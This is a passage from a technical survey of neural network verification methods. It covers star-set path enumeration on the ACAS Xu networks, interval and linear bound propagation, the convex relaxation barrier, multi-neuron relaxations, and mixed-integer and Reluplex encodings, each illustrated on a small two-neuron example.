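Testing properties 1 to 4 on 45 networks gives 180 instances. With a limit of ten minutes each, the breadth-first version solved about 90 and the depth-first version about 120. With all the optimisations, a single thread solved 166. Twelve threads on a laptop solved all 180, which no earlier tool had done, and the slowest instance took 408 seconds.

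The number of paths was large but far below the limit of 2^300. One instance of property 2 had 484,555 paths. A single thread checked them in 655 seconds, or about 740 paths a second, and a server with 48 cores took 15 seconds. In an earlier comparison, every tool ran out of memory on this instance or failed to finish within 55 minutes. Property 9 had 338,600 paths. The optimised tool took 88 seconds to check them, while NNV, the original implementation by Tran and colleagues, took three and a half hours for the same number of paths. On property 7, whose input set is the entire input space, the tool explored hundreds of millions of paths in 99 minutes before it found a violation.

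The small number of inputs helps to explain why enumeration works here. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of linear regions grows at most like n^(hd) for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of up to n neurons. For ACAS Xu this gives 50^30, or roughly 10^51, compared with 2^300, or roughly 10^90. The bound is still far above the path counts from Bak and colleagues, so it explains the trend but not the counts themselves.

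Even a small network can be impractical to check one path at a time if it has hundreds of inputs. Tran and colleagues tried exact enumeration on a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs but only 140 neurons, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network. They proved that the network gives the same answer for an image of a 1 if no pixel changes by more than 0.0058, while the best lossy method could prove this only up to 0.0048. But beyond 0.0058, the exact method produced so many stars that it ran out of memory, and on four larger classifiers it timed out after an hour. Bak and colleagues had some success with larger image networks when the allowed change was small enough, but they consider path enumeration the wrong approach for such networks.

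Froese and colleagues also show that enumerating the regions is essentially optimal in the worst case. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

### Near and distant forbidden outputs

Bak and colleagues also tested a mode of NNV that never splits. It encloses every unstable ReLU's graph in a triangle and propagates a single star through the whole network. It proved 68 of the 180 instances, about half of the 135 whose properties are true. It saved little time on the instances it proved. The largest difference was on an instance that took 1.2 seconds with the single star and 3.1 seconds with exact enumeration.

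The single star fails because its errors build up. A triangle contains points that the ReLU never produces, which loosens the bounds in the next layer. More neurons then look unstable, and each gets its own triangle. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect with zonotopes on an ACAS Xu network, where a merged set left many more neurons undecided than exact stars did. The paper calls the unnecessary splits "ghost splits". After six layers, the merged set can include forbidden outputs that the network never produces.

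On property 1, though, Neurify was much faster than enumeration. It computes coarse bounds from symbolic intervals and splits the problem only when those bounds don't settle it. Property 1 forbids the first output from exceeding 1,500, and on the first network that output always stays below 1. Even a bound a thousand times too high is enough to prove the property, whereas enumeration still has to visit every path. Neurify finished in 0.1 seconds on that network, compared with 10 seconds for enumeration. On the network that took enumeration 408 seconds, Neurify took 22.

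The same would happen with the small network if the property were y ≤ 1 instead of y ≤ 0.6. The interval bound of 1 is too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6, but it would prove y ≤ 1 immediately, while enumeration would still build its three stars.

Bak and colleagues consider property 1 odd because the system compares its outputs with one another, so their absolute size is irrelevant. With property 1 excluded, enumeration was generally faster than Neurify on instances that took more than about two seconds. Neurify also failed to solve seven instances, all on property 2. Results were mixed on the remaining properties, each of which applies to a single network. On property 9, enumeration took 88 seconds and Neurify took 393. ERAN, which combined zonotopes with an exact solver, took 318 seconds after dividing the input space into 6,300 regions. Property 7 has hundreds of millions of paths, but Neurify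 took only 13 minutes on it.

These comparisons use tools from 2020, and Bak and colleagues tuned their tool on the same networks they used to test it. They acknowledged the risk of overfitting but expected other control networks of this size to be similar. They concluded only that if explicit enumeration of millions of paths can be faster than bounding and refining, the bounding methods had a lot of room for improvement.

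### What else the paths can be used for

A merged set can prove a property, but only the separate stars show exactly which outputs the network can produce. Once a tool has computed the stars, it can test other properties on the same inputs without running the network again. The stars also show how much a lossy method overestimates the set of possible outputs.

If a property is false, the stars can be used to find every counterexample. Each star's polytope is a set of inputs, so adding the condition for a forbidden output to P leaves exactly the inputs in that star that violate the property. For the small network with the stricter limit y ≤ 0.4, the second star gives the inputs from 0.4 to 0.5 and the third gives those from 0.5 to 0.6, excluding 0.4 and 0.6. In one ACAS Xu example from Tran and colleagues, 60 of 421 stars reached the forbidden outputs, and the tool found all the counterexamples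 in about a second. They suggest using such sets to retrain the network. NNV's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still lists this ability.

Teuber and colleagues extended enumeration to two networks, such as an original and a compressed copy. Proving that their outputs differ by less than some ε for every allowed input is coNP-complete. Their tool passes a star through the original network, then sends the inputs in the resulting polytope through the copy, which may cut the polytope further. On each final piece, both networks are affine functions of the same t, so their difference is also affine, and linear programming finds its largest value.

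Suppose a compressed copy of the small network uses the weight 1.8 instead of 2. Both networks switch phase at the same points, so the copy adds no new cuts. Their outputs are equal on the first two stars, and on the third the difference grows to 0.1 at x = 1. If the copy instead switched its second neuron at 0.51, the tool would have to cut the third star again, producing a sliver from 0.5 to 0.51. In larger networks, switch points that nearly coincide like this can double the work, and solvers that use rounded arithmetic are unreliable on very small sets. Teuber and colleagues therefore use an exact solver to confirm that a piece is empty before they discard it.

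Pure enumeration took a total of 54,390 seconds on the nine pairs of networks that Teuber and colleagues tested. Replacing some of the splits with zonotope approximations, and refining these where necessary, reduced the total to 1,553 seconds. In a simulation where it was always known in advance when to stop splitting, the total was 635 seconds. The improved tool was faster than an exact merged encoding of both networks on all four ACAS Xu pairs, but slower on four of the five pairs of digit classifiers, which have 64 inputs instead of five. Given two minutes for each of 900 cases in which the networks disagree, the improved tool found an example of the disagreement in 890, while the merged encoding found one in 315 at best. For copies that differ only by rounded weights, however, Teuber and colleagues recommend ReluDiff, a specialised tool that bounds the difference directly.

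### Exact enumeration in 2025 and 2026

Star sets are still in use, but exact analysis with them is now mostly a last resort. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the teams' descriptions of their tools from the 2026 competition. NNV typically looks for counterexamples by sampling, then runs two lossy analyses of increasing precision, and runs the exact one only if those fail. Its Python successor, n2v, offers both exact and lossy star sets. Bak's tool, nnenum, now works at several levels of abstraction, and Vibecheck, a new tool from the same university, combines star sets with bound propagation and branch and bound.

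Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, report how the exact mode of the current NNV does on ACAS Xu. With a limit of 15 minutes per instance, it timed out on 9 of 20 instances of property 3 and 8 of 20 of property 4. The single-star mode left 7 and 8 undecided and took less than a second on average. Yet in 2020 the optimised enumerator had finished both properties on all 45 networks in at most 12 seconds each. The difference suggests that the implementation can matter as much as the number of paths. (A rival representation may be faster still. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) mentions a method based on face lattices, which record a polytope's corners, edges and higher faces, that outperformed exact star sets on these networks.)

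*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes the exact star method as often infeasible for high-dimensional inputs or very large networks. NNV now has a probabilistic mode for such cases, which runs the network on sampled inputs. Tumlin and colleagues used it on an object detector to compute a set that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, contains the outputs of at least 99.9 per cent of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution. This is a weaker guarantee than a proof for every input.

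Exact enumeration, though without star sets, is now also used for control systems, which often have few inputs. Yarbrough and colleagues' tool, Hyperlyve, checks networks that serve as Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function decreases as the system moves, much like energy, which proves that the system settles down. Hyperlyve steps from one linear region to the next across their shared faces and processes separate branches of the search in parallel, which makes it more than 150 times faster than competing enumeration tools. The network's slope is constant inside a region, so the tool only has to bound the nonlinear motion of the system itself. A verifier that bounds the network and the motion together over the whole domain gets loose bounds and has to split many times. Yarbrough and colleagues report proofs for systems that the leading verifiers currently can't handle.

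Some properties depend on only a few regions. A barrier certificate is a function whose boundary separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones, and its main condition concerns only that boundary. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes a search that starts from one region the boundary crosses and moves only to neighbours the boundary also crosses. If the boundary is connected, the search finds every region that matters and skips the rest.

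## How does bound propagation merge all activation patterns, and what is lost?

Bound propagation goes through the network layer by layer and computes bounds that hold for every allowed input, whichever activation pattern that input produces, instead of analyzing each pattern separately. The amount of computation therefore depends on the size of the network, not on the number of patterns. But the bounds can be too loose to prove a true property, and most research on these methods tries to tighten them without losing much speed.

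### Intervals

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper bound and each negative weight by its input's lower bound. A ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This covers both phases at once, because a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises.

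For the small network, this gives the same bound, y ≤ 1, as joining the branches of the program. The bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6 because the intervals allow the two neurons' outputs to be h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, which is an impossible combination.

### The triangle relaxation

A more precise method keeps the connection between each ReLU's input a and its output h. For an unstable neuron, the graph of the ReLU is a flat segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) followed by a rising one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is a triangle, described by three inequalities:

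h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

Stable neurons don't need a triangle, since h is always a or always 0. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) points out that the relaxation is exact if every neuron is stable. All the loss therefore comes from unstable neurons.

In the small network, the first neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, which gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2. The second has l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, and its lower edges are h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x − 0.5. Maximising h1 − 2·h2 under these inequalities is a linear program whose maximum is 0.75, at x = 0.5, h1 = 0.75 and h2 = 0. This bound is tighter than 1 but still above 0.6.

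The real network gives h1 = 0.5 at x = 0.5, so it cannot produce the point that breaks the limit. The triangle allows that point because (0.5, 0.75) lies on the line between the two ends of the first neuron's graph. It is a weighted average of the end at x = −1, where the neuron is inactive, and the end at x = 1, where it is active, with weights of 25 and 75 per cent. Applying the same weights to the second neuron would give h2 = 0.375 and therefore y = 0. But each neuron has its own triangle, so the linear program can use this average for the first neuron and the exact value at x = 0.5 for the second.

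The triangles also require the bounds l and u for every neuron. The tightest bounds come from solving two linear programs per neuron, starting with the first layer, and these programs grow with every layer. This soon becomes impractical because real networks can have millions of neurons.

### Working backwards from the output

Backward linear propagation gets similar bounds without a solver. It bounds each ReLU with one line above and one below, then substitutes these lines into the output formula. Its best-known versions are CROWN and DeepPoly, which *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes as mathematically identical.

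For the small network, it starts from y = h1 − 2·h2. To get an upper bound on y, it replaces h1 by its upper line, because h1 has a positive coefficient, and h2 by its lower line, because h2 has a negative one. The triangle has two lower edges and the method needs a single line, so it uses

h2 ≥ α(x − 0.5),

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Every such line lies on or below the graph of the ReLU. Substituting both lines gives

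y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its largest value is at one end of the interval. It equals 1 − α at x = 1 and 3α at x = −1, so the bound on y is the larger of 1 − α and 3α.

In a deeper network, the method repeats this step for each layer, working back from the output. It replaces each ReLU with a line, multiplies by the preceding layer's weights and collects the new coefficients, whose signs determine which lines to use next. At the input, this gives a linear bound on the output in terms of x, which the method evaluates at the worst corner of the input box.

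With a fixed activation pattern, the output of a one-hidden-layer network is W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where D has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The merged bound has the same form, apart from an added constant, but the entries of D for unstable neurons are the slopes of the bounding lines. In the small network, these slopes are 0.5 and α.

The method also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, so it treats each neuron in turn as the output and works back from there. A neuron in layer 10 takes about ten times as many steps as a neuron in layer 1. The total time is therefore quadratic in the number of layers (Salman et al., 2019, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*). All the steps are matrix operations, which graphics processors do quickly.

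Even so, repeating the whole computation thousands of times is slow. For the network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons mentioned earlier, Zhou and colleagues report that it takes about 10 seconds per subproblem, while re-evaluating the existing linear bounds on a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds. They report that verifiers generally compute the hidden-layer bounds once, at the start, and then improve only the output bound.

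### Choosing the slope

The bound depends heavily on α. In the small network, slope 1 gives y ≤ 3, which is worse than the interval bound, and slope 0 gives y ≤ 1. The best slope is 0.25, where 1 − α equals 3α. It gives y ≤ 0.75, the same bound as the linear program.

The two bounds agree because the line with slope α is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower edges, h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x − 0.5, and solving the linear program amounts to finding the best weights. Salman and colleagues showed that if l and u are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program in any ReLU network.

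DeepPoly and CROWN instead choose the slopes by a quick rule, typically taking 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The second neuron gets slope 0 because its interval extends further below zero than above it, and the resulting bound is no better than the interval bound. An older rule, which corresponds to zonotopes, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. In this example it gives a slope of 0.25, which is the best choice, but DeepPoly and CROWN generally do better on real networks.

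Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, replaced such rules with optimisation. Their method, now known as α-CROWN, computes the bound and how it changes with each slope, then adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent while keeping them between 0 and 1. Starting from slope 0 in the small network, it would raise α to about 0.25. Gradient descent may miss the best slopes, but every slope along the way gives a valid bound, so the method can stop at any time. Xu and colleagues say it can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program.

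Adjusting the slopes can also give a tighter bound than the linear program. The bounds l and u of a deeper neuron depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so adjusting those slopes also shrinks that neuron's triangle. A linear program can't do this, because l and u appear in its coefficients, and treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

Adding one neuron to the small network shows the effect. Let h3 = ReLU(y − 0.6), the amount by which the output exceeds the limit. Its true value is always 0. If all slopes are 0 or 1, the best available bounds on y are −1 and 1, so the new neuron's input is only known to lie between −1.6 and 0.4. A linear program that uses the triangle for this interval gives h3 ≤ 0.35. Optimised slopes lower the upper bound on y to 0.75, and the lines h1 ≥ 0.5x and h2 ≤ (x + 1)/4 raise the lower bound to 0.5x − (x + 1)/2 = −0.5. The new neuron's input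 then lies between −1.1 and 0.15, and backward propagation with the smaller triangle gives h3 ≤ 0.15.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, the linear program at first gave much tighter bounds than backward propagation with slopes set by a rule. Once gradient descent began adjusting the slopes, backward propagation soon gave the tighter bounds. A new linear program built from the improved hidden-layer bounds was slightly tighter still, so most of the gain had come from those hidden-layer bounds.

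### How the loss builds up

The loss can grow in proportion to the number of unstable neurons. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of m copies of the small network, each with its own input. Its largest output is 0.5·m, but the triangles give an upper bound of 0.75·m, so the excess is 0.25·m. Large weights in later layers would multiply the excess.

The loss grows with depth, as it did for the single star on the aircraft networks. The added neuron h3 is never active, but the best available bound, y ≤ 0.75, is too loose to show this, so the verifier treats h3 as unstable and relaxes it with another triangle. Salman and colleagues name this build-up from layer to layer as one of three sources of loss. The other two are the relaxation of each unstable neuron and the use of separate intervals for neurons in the same layer, which ignores how their inputs depend on one another.

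The width of a neuron's interval doesn't determine how much precision is lost there. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron whose input ranges from −2 to 18 with one whose input ranges from −4 to 4. At an impossible point where the wide neuron's input is 8 and the narrow one's is 0, the upper line is 1 above the true output for the wide neuron and 2 above it for the narrow one. In the small network's linear program, the gap at x = 0.5 is 0.25 for the network's first neuron and zero for its second, so the first neuron accounts for the whole difference between the program's maximum of 0.75 and the true maximum of 0.5.

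### The convex relaxation barrier

Many methods relax one neuron at a time. Some use intervals, zonotopes or pairs of lines, while others solve the dual problem, in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues put these methods in one framework and proved that none can give a tighter bound than the linear program with the best convex relaxation of each neuron, which for a ReLU is the triangle. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Even a dual derived from the original, unrelaxed network reaches the same value. For the small network, the barrier is 0.75, so no method in the family can prove y ≤ 0.6 without splitting.

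They then tested how much the barrier matters in practice by estimating the robust error of several image classifiers, which is the share of test images that a network misclassifies either unchanged or after some allowed change. The share of images for which a verifier finds no proof of robustness is an upper bound on this error. On a cluster of 1,000 machines, they solved the linear programs for every hidden neuron and for the output, which took more than 22 years of processor time.

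These results are for handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The exact solver had a one-hour limit, and where it ran out of time, only a range is known.

| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Ordinary test error | Robust error, exact solver | Upper bound, best linear program | Upper bound, fast propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.1% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
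| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.3% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For verifiability | 0.1 | 4.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| For verifiability | 0.3 | 39.2% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the linear program uses more computation to lower the fast bound by about 10 percentage points, but the result is still at least 27 points above the true robust error.

Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest change per pixel that the methods could prove harmless. For digit classifiers trained normally or on attacked images, this was between a fifth and two-thirds of the smallest change at which an attack succeeded. The true limit lies between the proven value and the attack's value, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. This comparison covered only ten images from each dataset.

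### What single-neuron relaxations can't express

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different bounds, so rewriting a network might tighten its bounds. Baader and colleagues studied which functions have a ReLU network that gets exact bounds on every input box.

For functions of one input, whether rewriting a network can make its bounds exact depends on the relaxation. Intervals can be exact for any piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls, but earlier work showed that they can't be exact for |x|, which changes direction at x = 0. The small network's function changes direction at x = 0.5, so rewriting it can't make intervals exact on every input range either. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for convex functions such as |x|. Baader and colleagues left open whether this extends to all piecewise linear functions of one input.

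With two inputs, every single-neuron relaxation fails to give exact bounds even for the maximum of two numbers. A network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the maximum, but the triangle relaxation allows 1.5, because at x₁ = x₂ = 1 it lets the ReLU output 0.5 instead of 0. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function gets exact triangle bounds on all boxes. Yet finding the exact range on any box takes only two evaluations, one at the lowest corner and one at the highest, because the function never falls when an input rises.

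One way around the problem is to relax a single neuron together with all its inputs, not just their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this and reports that its fast algorithm proves more than the best possible triangle-based method. In the example with the maximum, such a relaxation includes the inequality h ≤ 1 − x₂, where h is the output of the ReLU. The output x₂ + h is then at most 1, which is the exact bound. The relaxation doesn't help with the small network because each hidden neuron there has only one input, so the result is the same triangle as before.

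### Relaxing several neurons together

The small network needs a relaxation that covers both neurons together. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced a method for this, called k-ReLU, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. It handles neurons in groups of k, and first bounds sums and differences of their inputs. For the small network, these bounds show that the first neuron's input is always 0.5 larger than the second's.

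The method then goes through the four combinations of phases and finds the inputs that each one allows. The combination with the first neuron inactive and the second active allows none, so it drops out. Finally, the method computes the convex hull of the three remaining pieces, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them all. This set satisfies

h1 − h2 ≤ 0.5,

an inequality that no pair of separate triangles can provide. Since y = (h1 − h2) − h2 and h2 is never negative, y is at most 0.5. The bound is exact and proves the property without any splitting.

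k-ReLU enumerates the activation patterns of a small group of neurons and immediately merges them. The merged set keeps some information about which combinations of values are possible. But a group of k neurons has 2^k patterns, and computing the convex hull can itself take time exponential in k. A whole layer of 50 neurons could require merging 2^50 pieces. Singh and colleagues therefore use groups of two or three, and they cover larger groups by combining relaxations of the smaller groups inside them.

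They measured the gain on a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons by computing a box that contains every possible output. Its volume was about 4.5 × 10^14 with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. The differences are this large partly because the box has ten dimensions, one for each digit. Compared with separate triangles, each side was on average about five times shorter with pairs and eight times shorter with groups of three.

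*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) made joint relaxation faster by approximating the convex hull, and extended it to other activation functions. It verified up to 14 per cent more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30 per cent more on sigmoid networks, and up to 34 per cent more on tanh networks. It also verified a realistic autonomous-driving network within a few minutes.

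Adding more joint relaxation can take more time than it saves. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore apply it to only two or three neurons, all in one layer. They pick the neurons with a score adapted from the rules that verifiers use to choose case splits. Each set of initial lines yields four joint inequalities for two neurons and 20 for three. For each inequality, the method computes a bound for every combination of phases and keeps the loosest, so the result is valid for all of them.

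Shmuel and Katz built this partial method into the verifier Marabou, where it tightens the bounds once, before any splitting. They compared it with ordinary DeepPoly bounds and with joint relaxation of nearly all unstable neurons, on 344 robustness queries for digit classifiers. With a limit of just under four hours per query, the partial method solved 301, DeepPoly solved 202 and the nearly full method solved 94. On a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, they solved 98, 33 and 0 of 100 queries, respectively.

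The partial method wasn't always the best choice. On a network that mixes ReLUs with multiplication and softmax, the nearly full method solved all 36 queries, while the partial one solved 29 and DeepPoly 10. DeepPoly was also faster on several dozen easy queries that didn't need the tighter bounds. None of the six networks tested uses only ordinary ReLUs, and most use leaky ReLUs, which scale negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero. The results show that a few well-chosen joint bounds can justify the extra computation in Marabou, but the experiment compares only versions of that tool, not PRIMA or α-CROWN.

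### A limit for joint relaxations too

A joint relaxation of both neurons is exact for the small network, and Baader and colleagues show that the same is true for any network with one input and one hidden layer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that with more layers, even the best joint relaxation of each layer can miss the exact bound by an arbitrarily large amount.

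In their example, the first layer has two ReLUs with outputs u₁ and u₂. This layer can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two pairs must also contain the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) and at least 1 at every pair the first layer can produce. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0, even though the true minimum is 1. Scaling up the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large.

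Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the limit. For any fixed fraction of the layers less than the whole, Mao and colleagues construct a network for which relaxing that fraction together isn't enough. They insert layers that copy their inputs, so that no single relaxation covers both the part that produces the impossible point and the part that uses it. They conclude that no convex relaxation can be a complete verifier by itself. Joint relaxation may still reduce splitting, because it can give exact bounds while some neurons are still unstable.

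Mao and colleagues also show that for any given input set, one can rewrite a network so that the best joint relaxation becomes exact. The rewritten network computes the same function but clips its output to the true range. For the small network, the upper end of this clipping would be

0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − y).

This equals y whenever y ≤ 0.5, which always holds here, and it can't exceed 0.5 because a ReLU is never negative. But the construction requires knowing the true maximum beforehand, so it isn't a practical verification method.

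Clipping makes even interval bounds exact on one given input set, so this result contrasts less sharply with single-neuron relaxations than the paper suggests. The impossibility result from Baader and colleagues concerns the harder task of finding a single network that gets exact bounds on every box.

### Networks trained for verification

How much precision is lost also depends on how the network was trained. Ordinary training reduces the error on the training examples, while certified training reduces a bound on the worst error that any allowed change to the input could cause. This favours robust networks with tight relaxations.

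In the table above, the two networks with an allowed change of 0.1 have the same architecture. The best linear program overestimates the robust error by at least 27 percentage points for the network trained on attacked images, but by less than 3 for the one trained for verifiability. Even fast propagation overestimates it by only about 4 points for the second network. The exact solver finished within its time limit on the second network but not the first.

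Training for verifiability raised the ordinary test error from 3.3 to 4.1 per cent, but the true robust error was 14.5 per cent, compared with at least 16.3 per cent for the other network. For an allowed change of 0.3, the bounds were still fairly tight, but the ordinary test error rose to 39.2 per cent, which left the classifier of little use.

When Baader and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023, all the best training methods were based on intervals, even though tighter relaxations work better in verification. According to earlier research they cite, this is because a bound used in training should change continuously with the network's weights and not be too sensitive to them, and only interval bounds meet both conditions. DeepPoly's rule, for example, switches abruptly between slopes 0 and 1 as a neuron's interval shifts.

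Training with intervals reduces accuracy because it strongly restricts the functions a network can learn. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could give better networks if someone solved the optimisation problems. Mao and colleagues suggest trying joint relaxations for the same purpose but leave the practical algorithms to future work.

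## Can patterns be merged without losing precision?

A single formula can cover every activation pattern exactly, and it is short because each neuron adds only a few constraints. But a solver may still have to examine the patterns separately to find out whether the formula allows a counterexample.

### A 0/1 variable for each neuron

One way to express the choice is a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a variable z that is 0 if the neuron is inactive and 1 if it is active. If the neuron's input a lies between l and u, four inequalities connect it to the output h:

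h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ uz, h ≤ a − l(1 − z).

When z = 0, the output h must be 0, so h ≥ a requires a ≤ 0. When z = 1, h must equal a, so h ≥ 0 requires a ≥ 0. This is usually called the big-M encoding because u and −l act as large constants that switch off an inequality when it shouldn't apply. Stable neurons don't need a 0/1 variable.

For the small network, the inequalities are

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x, h1 ≤ z1, h1 ≤ x + 1 − z1,

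h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x − 0.5, h2 ≤ 0.5·z2, h2 ≤ x + 1 − 1.5·z2,

with x between −1 and 1. The solver has to maximise h1 − 2·h2. Choosing z1 = 0 and z2 = 1 would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, so the formula rules out the infeasible pattern without listing it.

A mixed-integer solver first lets every z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, this is the same as relaxing each neuron to its triangle. To see why, multiply h ≤ uz by −l, multiply h ≤ a − l(1 − z) by u, and add the results. The terms with z cancel, leaving

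h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),

which is the upper edge of the triangle. For the small network, the first linear program therefore gives 0.75 again, at x = 0.5 and z1 = 0.75.

Since z1 is not a whole number there, the solver branches on it. The maximum is 0 when z1 = 0 and 0.5 when z1 = 1, where h1 equals x. Both are below 0.6, so three linear programs prove the property without fixing the second neuron's phase. In the worst case, though, the solver has to try every combination of the 0/1 variables, which is path enumeration inside the solver.

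### How bounds shorten the search

The amount of search left depends heavily on l and u. Tight bounds make the triangles smaller and show that some neurons are stable. Tjeng and colleagues compute intervals first and solve linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable. On one digit classifier, their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds, most of it spent computing bounds.

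In tests on five digit classifiers, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, the total number of neurons was a poor guide to how hard a network was to verify. The verifier can drop a wrong label from the problem if the bounds prove that the label never scores highest.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Wrong labels ruled out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for verifiability | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 of 9 | 46 s |
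| Small convolutional, trained for verifiability | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 136 s |
| Two hidden layers, trained on attacked images | 400 | 55 | 4.8 of 9 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer, trained for verifiability | 500 | 298 | 0 of 9 | 312 s |

The verifier also handled a colour-image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, reaching its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 per cent of the images. That rate is low partly because the network misclassifies 73 per cent of the unaltered images, and those need no proof.

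Exactness makes a large difference to the answers. On small networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that, for changes limited per pixel, the best lossy method could prove safe less than half of the true distance to the nearest counterexample. But on the 500-neuron network in the table, an earlier lossy verifier proved 372 images robust on which the exact solver ran out of time.

### Splitting only when necessary

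SMT solvers, which symbolic execution tools use to check path conditions, can also take the whole network as one formula. The obvious translation writes each ReLU as an "or" of its two phases. The solver then tends to split on one neuron after another, which can produce 2^N subproblems for N neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that handles ReLUs directly and postpones these splits.

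Reluplex stores a neuron's input a and output h as two separate variables, and at first it doesn't require h to equal max(0, a). It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which gives every variable a value and keeps correcting those that are out of bounds. Once all the values are within bounds, Reluplex looks for neurons where h doesn't equal max(0, a) and changes one of the two variables. This may push other variables out of bounds, so the corrections continue. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after trying to repair it five times.

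Suppose we ask whether the small network's output y can reach 0.4. Reluplex might start with x = 0 and both neurons' outputs at 0. Since y is too low, Reluplex raises h1 to 0.4. The first neuron's input of 0 no longer matches its output of 0.4, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.4. This makes x = 0.4 and the second neuron's input −0.1, which agrees with its output of 0. Every condition now holds, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting.

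The tool proves that no answer exists by deriving bounds from the equations in any direction, including backwards from the output. If y is at least 0.6, then h1 = y + 2·h2 is also at least 0.6, because h2 is never negative. The first neuron must therefore be active, and x must be at least 0.6. The second neuron's input is then at least 0.1, so it is active too. With both neurons active, y equals 1 − x, which is at most 0.4 and contradicts the assumption. This proves the property y ≤ 0.6 without any splits. Bound propagation from the input leaves both neurons unstable because it doesn't use the assumption that y is at least 0.6.

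Larger networks do need splits, but far fewer than one per neuron. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the bounds fixed all the others. They compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple queries that all had solutions, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds each. The commercial mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three quickly without splitting, but timed out on the other five, which required splits. The SMT solvers MathSAT and Yices solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none.

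Tjeng and colleagues later found the opposite ranking on digit classifiers, where their mixed-integer verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They attribute the speedup to their tight encoding and their method of computing bounds. Since the two comparisons used different networks and encodings, they don't show that either kind of solver is better in general.

Postponing the splits did not always keep the number of cases small, either. Reluplex proved property 9 of ACAS Xu with 227,002 splits in nearly 28 hours. Three years later, the optimised star-set tool of Bak and colleagues checked all 338,600 paths for the same property in 88 seconds. The hardware was different, but the number of cases was similar in magnitude, and Reluplex took far longer on each one.

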